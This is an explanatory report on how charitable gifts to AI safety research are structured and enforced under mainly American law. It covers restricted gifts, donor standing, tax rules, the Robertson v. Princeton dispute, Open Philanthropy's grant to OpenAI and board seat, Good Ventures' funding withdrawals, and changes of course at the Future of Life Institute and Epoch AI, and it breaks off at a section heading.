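# Charitable funding of AI safety research: what donors and recipients promise, and how the promises are enforced

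## How charitable money is given, and who can enforce its terms

AI safety research is work on keeping artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or goals that their makers never intended. The companies that build AI pay for part of it. Wealthy people and foundations fund much of the rest through donations to nonprofit institutes, university groups and small independent projects. OpenAI, now best known for ChatGPT, also began as a nonprofit funded by donations. Its founders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, set it up in December 2015, and OpenAI (2025) stated in a court filing that it received about $133.2 million in charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020.

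A donor may expect an institute to publish its findings and stay out of commerce, while the institute may be hiring on the assumption that the donor will give again next year. If either changes course, the outcome depends on what they actually promised and who has the right to enforce the promise in court. Most of the relevant law is American because most of the money is. Donors are probably most surprised to learn that a person who gives a million dollars to a charity often has no more right to sue over how it is used than a stranger does.

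### One gift, five forms

Suppose a donor gives $1 million to an AI safety institute. The institute is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code, which exempts it from income tax and generally lets its donors deduct their gifts. Two years later, the board decides the institute needs revenue, and the staff start building an AI product to sell. The donor objects, but whether the objection has legal force depends largely on how the donor gave the money.

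A gift sent with no terms attached, or "for general purposes," is unrestricted. The recipient owns the money outright and may use it for any purpose stated in its founding documents. Donors sometimes believe they have restricted a gift when they have not. In *Derblom v. Archdiocese of Hartford* (2023), the Connecticut Supreme Court considered a bequest of about $4.7 million from Fred Rettich to a Catholic school in the town of Madison, "or its successor, for its general uses and purposes." Rettich had wanted Madison families to have a Catholic school in their own town. Less than three years after his estate paid, the archdiocese announced that it would close the school and open a new one elsewhere. Parents founded a corporation to continue the school in Madison and, together with students and the executrix of the estate, sued to have the unspent money go to their school or back to the estate.

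The parents argued that "general uses and purposes" was itself a restriction. The judges disagreed because every charity must already spend every gift on its stated purposes, so the parents' reading would make all gifts "restricted" and leave the word meaningless. A donor who gives the AI institute an unrestricted million is in much the same position as Rettich's estate. That donor can protest, stop giving and write to the state's attorney general, but has no term of the gift to enforce.

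A restricted gift is one that the institute accepts for a stated use, such as research on how to detect deception by AI models. The institute holds the money but must spend it on that use. Courts may treat the institute as a trustee, which makes the gift a charitable trust, meaning property that its holder must by law use for a stated charitable purpose. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, a summary of American trust law that judges often follow, a gift to a hospital to support medical research creates a trust, but a gift for the hospital's general purposes does not. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted this distinction in *Musk v. Altman* (2026).

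The restriction applies only to the million dollars, though. If the institute spends that sum on deception research and builds its product with other people's money, it has complied. If it spends the million on the product, the donor in many states still cannot sue unless the gift document reserves a right for the donor, such as a right of reverter. Under that right, the money comes back to the donor if the institute breaks the condition.

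A donor's wording also affects whether a gift is restricted. The instructions for the federal return that charities file define a donor's restriction as a use more specific than the broad limits in the charity's own articles or bylaws. OpenAI relied on this definition when Musk sued over his gifts. If the institute's charter already commits it to making AI safe, a donor who asks it in a cover letter to "make AI safe" may therefore add no restriction, although the judge in Musk's case did not think such an overlap defeated his claim.

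Professional funders usually avoid these uncertainties with a grant agreement, a contract that sets out how the money may be used, when it will be paid, what reports are due and when the funder may stop paying. Suppose the agreement splits the $1 million into four yearly installments of $250,000. When the institute turns to its product after two years, it owns the $500,000 it has received, subject to the contract, and the funder still owns the other $500,000. The funder can withhold the remaining installments if the agreement allows it. As a party to the contract, it can also sue in its own name for breach, and it can demand misspent money back where the agreement provides for that. These options depend on how the agreement is written. If it covers deception research but doesn't mention commercial work, the funder has no grounds under it to object to the product as long as the research gets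 done.

Many large donors give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity. The donor pays $1 million into the account, takes the tax deduction at once, and later recommends a grant to the institute. According to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, the charity has legal control of the money once the donor pays it in, and the donor keeps only "advisory privileges." The charity need not follow the donor's advice. The charity therefore makes the grant to the institute, and only the charity can impose restrictions on it. Schwab, a large provider of these accounts, tells donors in writing that they cannot attach material conditions.

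Courts have mostly ruled against such donors when they sued the charities that ran their accounts. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that Philip Pinkert could not sue over the fees that Schwab's charity took from his account. In Nevada, a donor whose money had gone into a fund without restrictions lost because he no longer had any legal interest in it. The Fairbairns, a couple who donated stock to Fidelity's charity, did better at first. They said the charity had made them specific promises about how it would sell the stock, and its legal control over the account did not defeat their claim, Bloomberg Law reported. None of these donors was suing the charity that ultimately receives an account's money. OpenAI told the court that no donor of this kind had ever won the right to do so, but the judge let Musk's claim go forward.

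A project too new to have its own tax exemption can work through a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives donations for the project. As with a donor-advised fund, the donor gets the tax deduction, and the sponsor must keep real control over how it uses the money.

The donor may also have only pledged the $1 million. If the institute turns commercial before the payment date, the donor can withhold the money, and the institute must then decide whether to sue. Whether a court would enforce the pledge depends on the state and the facts. A donor has the most leverage before paying and much less afterwards. If a donor goes bankrupt, its estate can sometimes recover past gifts from the institute, as recipients of grants from the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX learned.

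### What the charter binds

Whichever form the gift took, the institute promised to use it for the purposes stated in its founding documents, usually called a certificate or articles of incorporation, and the donor did not have to negotiate this promise. A charity must use everything it owns for those purposes. The California Supreme Court held in 1953 that all the assets of a purely charitable corporation are subject to a charitable trust, whose terms are the purposes in its articles. Delaware's highest court took a similar view in 1991 of gifts from the founder of a charitable corporation. OpenAI cited both decisions in its defense, arguing that these general commitments apply to every gift to a charity and so could not count as special terms of Musk's gifts.

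Suppose the institute's charter commits it "to conduct research that reduces risks from AI, for the public benefit." The institute could sell a product without breaking that commitment, as charities such as museums and universities do when they charge for tickets or tuition. But if the product has nothing to do with reducing risk, or if the profits go to private owners, the attorney general could go to court, even if no donor had attached a condition.

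The charter gives a donor limited protection, because founders tend to write purposes broadly and boards can usually amend them. OpenAI's 2015 certificate stated that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable." The amended certificate of April 2020 replaced this with a commitment to "seek to distribute" the technology "when applicable." Some states require a charity to use money it received before an amendment for the old purposes. Even so, a donor who cares about one particular feature of a charity, such as open publication, takes a risk in relying on the charter.

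### Who may go to court

The attorney general, a state's chief law officer, is the main enforcer of these duties. The ALI Adviser, a publication of the American Law Institute, traces the role to the English Crown's lawyers, who defended subjects unable to defend themselves, including charities. A charitable trust needs someone to act for its beneficiaries because it serves the public, or some large and shifting part of it, and these people may not know they are beneficiaries. An ordinary trust has named beneficiaries who will notice if the trustee spends their money on something else.

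Keeping the right to sue in one office also limits the number of lawsuits. If anyone with a grievance could take a charity to court, the charity might spend its gifts on lawyers. The Connecticut Supreme Court gave this reason the most weight in the Rettich case. The drawback is weak supervision. Iris Goodwin wrote in *Donor Standing to Enforce Charitable Gifts* (2005) that charities often spend restricted gifts on general operations or other uses the donor did not intend, and that attorneys general find it virtually impossible to monitor them all.

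People inside the charity can sue as well. According to OpenAI's summary, California's statute lists the charity itself, its officers and directors, anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets (including a right to get them back), the attorney general, and a "relator," a private person whom the attorney general authorizes to sue. A former director cannot start a suit, but the California Supreme Court held in 2023 that a director who has already sued may continue after losing the seat (Nonprofit Issues, 2023). A director of the invented institute who objects to the product would therefore be safer filing before the next board election.

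States disagree about whether donors can sue to enforce the terms of their gifts. In *Carl J. Herzog Foundation, Inc. v. University of Bridgeport* (1997), the Connecticut Supreme Court refused to let a foundation enforce the terms of its own completed gift. In 2001, a New York appeals court allowed a donor's widow to sue St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center. The widow herself had told the attorney general's office that the hospital was misusing the money, and the court wrote, as quoted by Church Law & Tax, that "there is no substitute for a donor" with a personal interest in the restriction.

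In 2012 the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts* adopted New York's position, listing the person who creates a charitable trust among those who may enforce it. Its drafters thought that charitable trusts had long been underenforced and that donors were unlikely to bring the harassing suits that the old rule guards against. That seems right, though the Robertson case below suggests that a suit by a determined donor's family can also be expensive. Musk and OpenAI disputed, among other things, how far California has moved in this direction.

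The remaining way in is for people with a "special interest" in the gift, and courts keep it narrow. A pastor can enforce a trust that pays the pastor's salary. A poor resident of a small town can ordinarily enforce a trust for the medical care of its needy, and in Connecticut the owners of land next to a park managed to enforce the trust behind the park. Students have mostly failed, because a student body is large and changes every year. A newer *Restatement*, on charitable nonprofit organizations, would let a private party in only on meeting all of these conditions:

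- The attorney general is not acting to protect the assets.
- The assets will go unprotected unless the private party can sue.
- The misconduct is egregious, or the circumstances are serious and urgent.
- The remedy sought would serve the purposes of the charity or of the gift.
- The private party has a substantial connection to the charity and the matter at issue, or to the assets.

Results are still hard to predict, and the Connecticut judges conceded that one could probably find a case somewhere to support almost any claim under the doctrine. The doctrine is hard to apply to an AI safety charity because, if the purpose is to benefit humanity, everyone is a beneficiary and nobody has a better claim than anybody else. The institute's own researchers might come closest to qualifying. In 1977 the Alabama Supreme Court allowed students, staff and faculty to sue over their college's finances,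 but that case involved serious allegations of fraud.

### How a restriction ends

A charity can sometimes lawfully get out of a restriction it has accepted. Nearly every state has adopted some version of the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act (UPMIFA), a model law on the funds that charities hold. The New Hampshire General Court's *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act* shows how the law works.

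The easy way for a charity to drop or change a restriction is to get the donor's consent in writing or in an electronic record. The money must still go to the charity's charitable purposes, so the donor and the institute could not agree to turn the gift into start-up capital for the staff.

If the donor refuses, or has died, the charity can apply to a court. A judge may change a fund's purpose if it has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful, but the new use must be consistent with the charitable purposes expressed in the gift document. The charity must notify the attorney general, who gets a chance to be heard. If a gift funded the study of one named AI model and the developer withdrew that model a year later, the institute would have a good case for studying the model's successors instead. The prospect of earning more money from a product would be a poor argument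 that deception research had become impracticable.

New Hampshire also lets charities act without a judge on small, old funds. The fund must be worth less than $25,000 and be more than 25 years old, one of the same four grounds must apply, and the charity must notify the attorney general and then wait 60 days. Few gifts for AI safety could qualify yet, because the field is young.

UPMIFA grew out of an older doctrine, cy pres, whose name comes from the Norman French for "as near as possible." Under cy pres, a court redirects a gift to a similar purpose when the original terms would be impossible or illegal to carry out. Traditionally, the court must find that the donor had a general charitable aim and that the choice of recipient was secondary to it. If the invented institute closed with $300,000 of the restricted gift unspent, a judge might send the money to another group working on deception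 in AI, provided the donor seemed to care more about the research than about who did it. The other group could not normally start the case itself. Courts in California and New York have held that a possible recipient lacks standing, the legal right to bring a claim.

The donor's representatives may have no right to take part in these proceedings. When Dartmouth College asked to change the use of a bequest from Robert Keeler, his executor tried to intervene. The New Hampshire Supreme Court refused because the old special-interest rules do not apply to a request under UPMIFA, according to Nonprofit Issues' *"Special Interest" Standing Doctrine To Contest Gifts Abrogated Under UPMIFA*. The court also rejected the estate's claim to a "vested interest" in the funds under the state and federal constitutions, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2023) reported. That left the attorney general as the only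 party besides Dartmouth with a right to be heard on Keeler's wishes.

### The tax rules behind safety grants

Tax law also imposes duties that apply regardless of donors' wishes. Every 501(c)(3) organization is either a public charity or a private foundation. According to the IRS's *EO operational requirements*, a public charity gets more of its support from the general public or government, while a family or small group typically controls a private foundation and funds it from a few sources. One way to qualify as a public charity is to receive more than a third of support from gifts, grants and income related to the charity's purpose, and no more than a third from investments. The tests also limit how much of a single large donor's money counts, which can make it harder for a safety institute that depends on one or two rich supporters to qualify.

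A private foundation must spend 5% of the value of its investment assets, with some adjustments, on charitable purposes each year. Grants to other charities count. A foundation with $200 million invested must therefore spend about $10 million a year. If it spent only $7 million, it would owe a 30% tax on the missing $3 million, or $900,000, for each year or part of a year that the shortfall lasted. If it still failed to make up the difference within 90 days of a notice from the IRS, it would owe a further tax of 100% of the missing amount, according to the agency's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*. A foundation may set money aside for up to five years for certain major projects, and it may carry forward past overpayments.

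Public charities have no such minimum, and neither do the donor-advised funds they run. A donor to one of these funds can take the tax deduction this year and leave the money there for a decade. The payout rule pushes foundations to give steadily, but it doesn't guarantee money to any particular recipient. A foundation that stops funding the invented institute can meet its 5% minimum by giving to someone else.

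Foundations must also monitor some of their recipients. Grants to public charities are exempt, which is one reason an institute wants that status. A foundation must exercise what the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* calls expenditure responsibility when it makes a grant to another private foundation, a social welfare group or a body without charitable status, such as an informal research collective or a for-profit safety company. Loans count as grants under this rule, as do investments that a foundation makes to advance its mission.

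Before it pays, the foundation looks into the recipient's history and management and gets an officer of the recipient to sign a written commitment. The recipient agrees to repay anything it does not use for the grant's purpose, to report every year on its spending and progress, to make its books available, and not to use the money for lobbying or elections. The foundation then reports the grant to the tax agency. It owes tax on the grant if it fails in any of three duties: seeing that the recipient spends the grant properly, getting reports, and passing them on. If the recipient diverts the money, the foundation can protect itself by suspending payments and taking reasonable steps to recover the money. The law therefore requires foundations to obtain the repayment clause that individual donors often forget, but only for grants to organizations that are not public charities.

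The ban on private benefit matters most when a charity goes commercial. A 501(c)(3) organization may not pass its net earnings to insiders such as founders and directors, or operate mainly for the benefit of other private parties. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* notes that the private-benefit rule has roots in the common law of charitable trusts. If the institute sold its software to a company at a fair price, it would probably keep its exemption. If it sold the software for almost nothing to a company that its own staff owned, it could lose its exemption. The tax agency would decide whether to revoke the exemption, and the donor would not get the million dollars back if it did.

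### What a fight costs: Robertson v. Princeton

The best-known American dispute over a restricted gift is the Robertson family's lawsuit against Princeton University. In 1961 Charles and Marie Robertson gave $35 million to support graduate training at Princeton's Woodrow Wilson School. A separate Robertson Foundation held the money, and the family had a minority of the seats on its board, which gave them standing to sue that most donors' heirs lack. Their son William and other relatives sued in 2002, claiming that Princeton had violated the terms of the gift (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Princeton Legal Battle Raises Questions*, 2008). According to The Daily Beast, they complained that the university had not used the money to train students for the federal government.

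By June 2008 the $35 million had grown to more than $900 million. The financial crisis then cut it to an assumed value of about $700 million, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Robertson lawsuit settled*. The two sides settled that December, a few weeks before the trial was due to start, so there was no verdict on whether Princeton had broken its promise.

Under the settlement described in Princeton University's *Settlement retains Princeton's control, use of Robertson funds* (2008), the Robertson Foundation would dissolve and the university would take full control of its assets, which would still fund the graduate program. The family's side would receive $40 million over three years for legal fees, and a new foundation of the family's choosing would receive $50 million over seven years to prepare students for government service. With roughly $10 million in interest, the total came to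 about $100 million, or between 11% and 14% of the fund, and Princeton kept the rest. The plaintiffs called the agreement the largest donor-intent settlement in history.

The Daily Princetonian (2008) reported that each side had by then spent more than $40 million on the case, and that university officials expected a trial to cost each side another $20 million. Without adjusting for inflation, the two legal bills together came to more than twice the original gift. Much of this money came from charitable funds. The $40 million reimbursement and the $50 million for the new foundation both came out of the Robertson endowment. The family had been paying its lawyers from the Banbury Fund, a charitable foundation that Charles Robertson had set up in the 1940s. According to Princeton University, that fund shrank from about $50 million to under $10 million during the suit.

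## Open Philanthropy: a board seat at OpenAI, ordinary grant terms, and the power to stop funding

The Robertsons sued Princeton four decades after giving their money, when they had little leverage besides a lawsuit. A funder that makes new grants every year has cheaper options than suing. It can ask for a seat on the recipient's board, write conditions into a grant agreement, or decline to renew a grant. Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025, has done all three in AI safety. It is the field's largest funder, and most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

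### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit just over a year old, Open Philanthropy recommended giving it $10 million a year for three years. The $30 million total was a little under a quarter of the contributions OpenAI reported for 2016 to 2020. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the money was unrestricted general support. Open Philanthropy received no shares, but its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other director.

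Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it was paying mainly for the relationship with OpenAI. It thought the funding would probably do some good in itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership." It reasoned that if AI that could transform society arrived within about 20 years, the few organizations building the most advanced systems would matter far more than groups that only studied the risks. It counted two such organizations, OpenAI and DeepMind. It also thought that nobody could plan well for events ten or more years away, so being close to one of these organizations and able to react seemed better than backing a particular line of research. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research.

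At its launch, OpenAI had stressed distributing AI as widely as possible, while Open Philanthropy thought that some breakthroughs might have to stay secret. By 2017, Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement between the two organizations but expected that new ones could arise.

OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy, to its credit, disclosed all this on the grant page. A problem remains, because by its own account Open Philanthropy had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisors, at least two of whom worked for OpenAI.

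### What one director could do

In mid-2021 Karnofsky was one of nine directors, three of whom were OpenAI employees. He could ask questions, see internal information and try to persuade the others, but he could not block a decision alone. The seat also gave him a director's right to sue to protect the charity's assets, which the $30 million grant did not. But directors owe their duties to the charity, so he could not have used that right just to get Open Philanthropy what it wanted.

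The threat of not renewing the grant was also weak. Open Philanthropy had planned to review the grant in depth after three years and ask whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing risk. Before then, OpenAI created a for-profit arm and secured $1 billion from Microsoft, a hundred times Open Philanthropy's yearly installment.

According to Loeber's reconstruction in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Karnofsky resigned from the board in the fall of 2021 because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic, a competitor, with her brother. OpenAI put out no press release. Helen Toner, who had worked under Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy before moving to Georgetown University, replaced him, according to Kanebridge News' *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*. Loeber infers that Karnofsky chose her, which seems likely, though the published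 grant description gave Open Philanthropy no right to name a successor.

In November 2023 Toner and other directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Hetzner (2024) reported that he returned within days and that she resigned later that year. According to Inside Philanthropy, only Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora, remains from that board. The episode shows that a director can at most help dismiss the chief executive, which requires other directors' votes and may be reversed within a week.

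Karnofsky later defended the grant, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the board seat had let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early stage. The fullest defense comes from a commenter in the forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, who had gone back through messages from 2016 and discussed them with Karnofsky. The commenter wrote that Karnofsky had kept safety and governance on the leadership's agenda, but admitted that it is hard to show what difference any one director makes. The commenter also argued that without the $30 million, OpenAI would most likely have run low on money sooner and set up its for-profit arm earlier, or its other funders would have given more. The commenter put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at effectively zero.

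Another participant was unconvinced, arguing that frontier research is a gamble and that $30 million buys more attempts at the impressive result that attracts a large investor. The defender replied that the money was replaceable, because OpenAI would only have needed to raise another $30 million to keep going, which takes a much less impressive result than raising $1 billion.

The defender probably has the stronger argument, but it also weakens the original case for the grant. If OpenAI could easily have replaced the money, Open Philanthropy did little harm by giving it but also gained little leverage. The grant's value would then depend on what Karnofsky achieved on the board, which even his defender finds hard to demonstrate.

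Many people in AI safety belong to effective altruism (EA), the movement for doing as much good as possible. A critic in the *Sam Altman Open AI Discussion Thread* wrote that EA had lent Altman its credibility in exchange for a board seat without first having good reason to trust him, and had then mostly refrained from criticizing him. This complaint seems to me more serious than the one about the money.

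 A funder can withhold next year's installment, but it can't easily take back an endorsement.

### What grant terms require now

Most recipients of safety grants get an award document and a contact at the funder, and never give the funder a board seat. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* describes the usual terms, but each recipient's award document governs its grant.

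Coefficient usually recommends grants for other entities to pay, including the Good Ventures Foundation and donor-advised funds at two public charities, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and National Philanthropic Trust. The paying entity does its own checks and could refuse, but more than 99% of recommended grants have gone through. The choice of payer can affect the recipient's tax status. When a US charity has to show that it is a public charity, money from the two donor-advised funds counts as public support, but money from the Good Ventures Foundation does not. An institute funded almost entirely by Moskovitz and Tuna can therefore appear on its tax return to have broader support than it does.

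A grant is either general support or restricted to a project. A recipient that wants to change its budget or activities significantly must ask its program officer, and the parties may have to amend the grant documents. Coefficient also caps overhead, such as rent and administration. On $1 million in direct research costs, a university can charge at most $100,000 in overhead, and other organizations can typically charge $150,000.

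Most awards have an end date. By then, the recipient of a restricted grant must have spent the money or formally committed it, for example by signing a contract or placing an order. Suppose the AI institute has a restricted grant of $1 million that ends on December 31, and it has spent $700,000 and signed a $200,000 contract for computing time. It must return the remaining $100,000 or ask for an extension at least a month before the deadline. If the award has no end date, the institute can keep spending on the same project until the money runs out. Coefficient's rule on returning leftover money at the end of a project doesn't apply to general support.

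Reporting requirements vary, but program officers mostly follow a grant's progress through phone calls and direct questions. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation requires written reports when the tax rules on expenditure responsibility apply. Coefficient tells recipients to spend as little time on these reports as possible, because its own staff typically never see them and base renewal decisions on their conversations with recipients instead.

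Coefficient Giving posts basic information about grants on its website by default and asks recipients not to announce a grant until they have been paid. Its privacy policy allows exceptions where publicity could put people at risk. Recipients do not have to credit Coefficient in their papers. The general terms do not require recipients to publish their research findings, so a donor who wants open publication would have to require it in the individual award.

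**Installments and termination.** The general terms set no payment schedule and list no grounds for ending a grant early, so both depend on the award document. Other foundations' agreements often let the funder suspend payment if it is not reasonably satisfied with progress, or if the recipient's leadership, ownership or tax status changes. If a charity handed its work to a company, such a clause would give the funder some protection, mainly for money the charity had not yet received or spent.

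Government grants can be stricter. One example is the sample terms of DCMS, the British culture ministry, though they were not written for AI safety. The ministry pays in installments, each tied to one financial year. The recipient may use the money only for the described project, needs written consent before any material change, and may not keep any money unused at the end of the period. If the institute had $250,000 for the year and spent $200,000, it could not simply carry the other $50,000 forward, as it could under a three-year Coefficient grant.

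A fund that pools other people's donations also has to consider what it promised its donors. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants to individuals and new projects from 2017 until 2026, when its managers decided to step back. They explained in *Closing the LTFF* that they closed the fund rather than look for successors because donors had trusted them to see that the money went to its intended purposes. The fund's parent organization launched a Transformative AI Fund in its place, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*.

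Coefficient's terms would give it fairly good recourse against an institute that misspent a restricted grant, but much less against one that took general support and then changed direction. In the second case, the funder is relying on the recipient wanting to be funded again.

### Good Ventures changes course

In 2024 the donor, Good Ventures, announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It had already told the most directly affected recipients. It apologized to them and wrote that the decision did not reflect the value of their work. It also said that the decision was its own and not that of Open Philanthropy's staff.

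Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas. Readers commenting on *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), a forum post by Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, named wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and "digital minds" (whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally). Some of the other areas were also related to AI.

In long replies to questions there, Moskovitz wrote that every area he funded took energy and attention as well as money, and that he felt responsible for what recipients did even when he could not know them all. Of the rationality community, which formed around the discussion site LessWrong and overlaps with AI safety, he wrote, "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore." He accepted that he was probably leaving valuable work unfunded. Many readers summarized his reasons as fear of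 bad publicity, which he said was too narrow.

His sharpest critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong. Habryka thought the new policy worked more like a blacklist of people and ideas than a narrowing of priorities. He repeated the charge in a podcast, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, which its hosts called "pretty one sided." He had a stake in the matter because Open Philanthropy had funded Lightcone. Its 2023 grant was $2.96 million over two years, including $370,000 as a final payment for Lightcone's work outside LessWrong and new projects, according to *Lightcone Infrastructure — General Support (2023)*. When Habryka described people growing afraid to work on unpopular questions, Moskovitz did accept that his decisions had had a chilling effect, but said he had not intended it.

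### What the dropped recipients got

Open Philanthropy calls a final payment of this kind an "exit grant." In October 2023 it recommended about $1.87 million for the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, to cover roughly a year of operations (Longterm Wiki, *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*). In July 2024 the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, got $423,500 for AI policy work (Good Ventures, *Foundation for American Innovation — Exit Grant*, 2024), and New York University's wild animal welfare program got $200,000 (Good Ventures, *New York University — Wild Animal Welfare Program (2024)*).

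*Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, by the research charity Wild Animal Initiative, is the most detailed account of losing Open Philanthropy's funding, which had supplied about half the charity's budget. The charity learned in the summer of 2024 that the funding would end, but its existing grant of $2 million a year would run until June 30, 2026, so it had nearly two years to prepare. Another foundation, the Navigation Fund, then offered about $1 million to cover the second half of 2026. Even so, the charity expected to cut its funding for academic researchers by 50% to 80%.

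That is generous notice compared with what many charities get, but one commenter on Berger's post thought a dominant funder owes more than an ordinary one. The commenter compared the exit to a mass layoff, for which American law requires advance notice because so many people will be looking for the same jobs at once. Similarly, when one funder leaves a small field, all its former recipients turn to the same few remaining donors.

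No such law protects grant recipients. If Good Ventures had stopped paying Wild Animal Initiative in 2025, the charity might have sued for breach, depending on the grounds for stopping in its agreement. But Good Ventures let the grant finish its term, and a charity has no general right to a renewal. A charity would have a better argument if someone with authority had promised to renew the grant and it had hired staff in reliance on that promise. The Navigation Fund avoided this risk by calling its commitment non-binding. Program officers at Open Philanthropy could not safely have made such promises either because, as Berger had explained, they only recommended grants and did not control Moskovitz and Tuna's money.

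A funder can reverse this kind of withdrawal. According to an October 2025 update in the same discussion, Good Ventures would again consider digital minds, along with more right-of-center AI policy work. Recipients had no say in either decision.

### How much depends on one source

Moskovitz told his critics that "my apparent power comes from not having alternate funding sources," and that he had no structural control over Open Philanthropy. The figures bear him out on the first point. These are estimates from the 2026 *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* for the larger funders:

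| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20 million |

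With the bulletin's smaller funders included, Coefficient accounted for almost three-quarters of the 2025 total and would account for a little over half in 2026. These shares are rough because some money appears twice and several entries are guesses. Coefficient's own count for 2025 is lower, at $351 million for technical safety, security and building the field. It was $168 million the year before, and Coefficient expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

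Berger reported that Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. If its AI safety funding had the same mix, Good Ventures alone paid for nearly 60% of the field that year. Some of the alternative funders also overlap with Good Ventures. For example, Moskovitz, who co-founded Good Ventures, is one of the first donors to Lightcone Commons, a fund that Habryka announced in 2026.

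Dependence on one funder also leaves gaps in the field where that funder cannot or will not give. 80,000 Hours' *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* listed several kinds of work that Open Philanthropy was not funding, or not fully funding. Some think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear influenced by an American organization. Foundations cannot give to political campaigns. Most research on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, fell below Open Philanthropy's bar, and researchers who disagree with that judgment have few other places to apply.

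Moskovitz had once proposed reducing the dependence by giving an independent grantmaker a large lump sum as an endowment and letting it decide how to spend the money. His team told him that critics would hold him responsible for its grants anyway. Habryka, who had argued for an endowment for years, thought that by 2024 it was too late. An endowment would have changed the legal position more than any promise to consult recipients, because Good Ventures could not have withdrawn the money after giving it.

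In 2017 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient, explained that it was often reluctant to fund too much of any organization's budget, because the recipient might become dependent on it and accountable mainly to it. It now urges its strongest recipients to plan for larger budgets. It recently recommended $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization, and more than $70 million over two years for the safety lab Redwood Research. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is also using a large grant renewal to grow. Coefficient defends expanding these groups so quickly by arguing that transformative AI may be only a few years away and that organizations need time to hire before other donors arrive. It has publicly sought those donors since at least October 2025, when it published *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*. It expects more philanthropic money but says it does not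 know how much or when, and the groups it is helping to expand will have to pay salaries in the meantime.

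## Changes of course that no grant condition covered: the Future of Life Institute and Epoch AI

A funder's threat to stop giving only works on a recipient that needs the money. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity that works to reduce risks from powerful technologies, has needed very little from new donors since 2021, when one gift of cryptocurrency brought it roughly half a billion dollars. It has since put much more effort into political campaigning. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, still relies on outside funders. It angered some supporters twice in 2025, first by disclosing late that OpenAI had paid for a math test Epoch had built, and then when three of its staff left to found a company that aims to automate all work. Nobody seems to have identified a grant condition that either organization broke, so the critics had to rely on persuasion.

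### Musk's $10 million for research grants

FLI's five founders included the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In January 2015, when it was less than a year old, FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, and Musk then announced that he would give it $10 million. The money was for "a global research program aimed at keeping AI beneficial to humanity" (Galef, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*). Researchers anywhere in the world could apply. Most of the money would go to technical work on AI and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy, according to CSER (2015), a research center at Cambridge that Musk advised.

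Open Philanthropy reported that FLI set aside $6 million of the gift for its first call for proposals. Open Philanthropy also contributed some money. According to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, FLI announced that July that 37 research teams would share about $7 million from the two donors. That averages about $190,000 per team.

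Musk probably paid the $10 million in installments. FLI's tax returns, summarized in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, list only $2.1 million in contributions from all donors in 2015 and about $12.8 million in total from 2015 to 2019. Some of his money may instead have reached researchers by another route.

The announced purpose was narrower than FLI's general mission, which covers "research and initiatives for safeguarding life" well beyond AI. The donation therefore looks like a restricted gift, and the 2015 grants fit the restriction. But the restriction covered only Musk's $10 million, not FLI's later use of other donors' money. FLI now refuses donations from AI companies, including Musk's own.

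### Buterin's cryptocurrency

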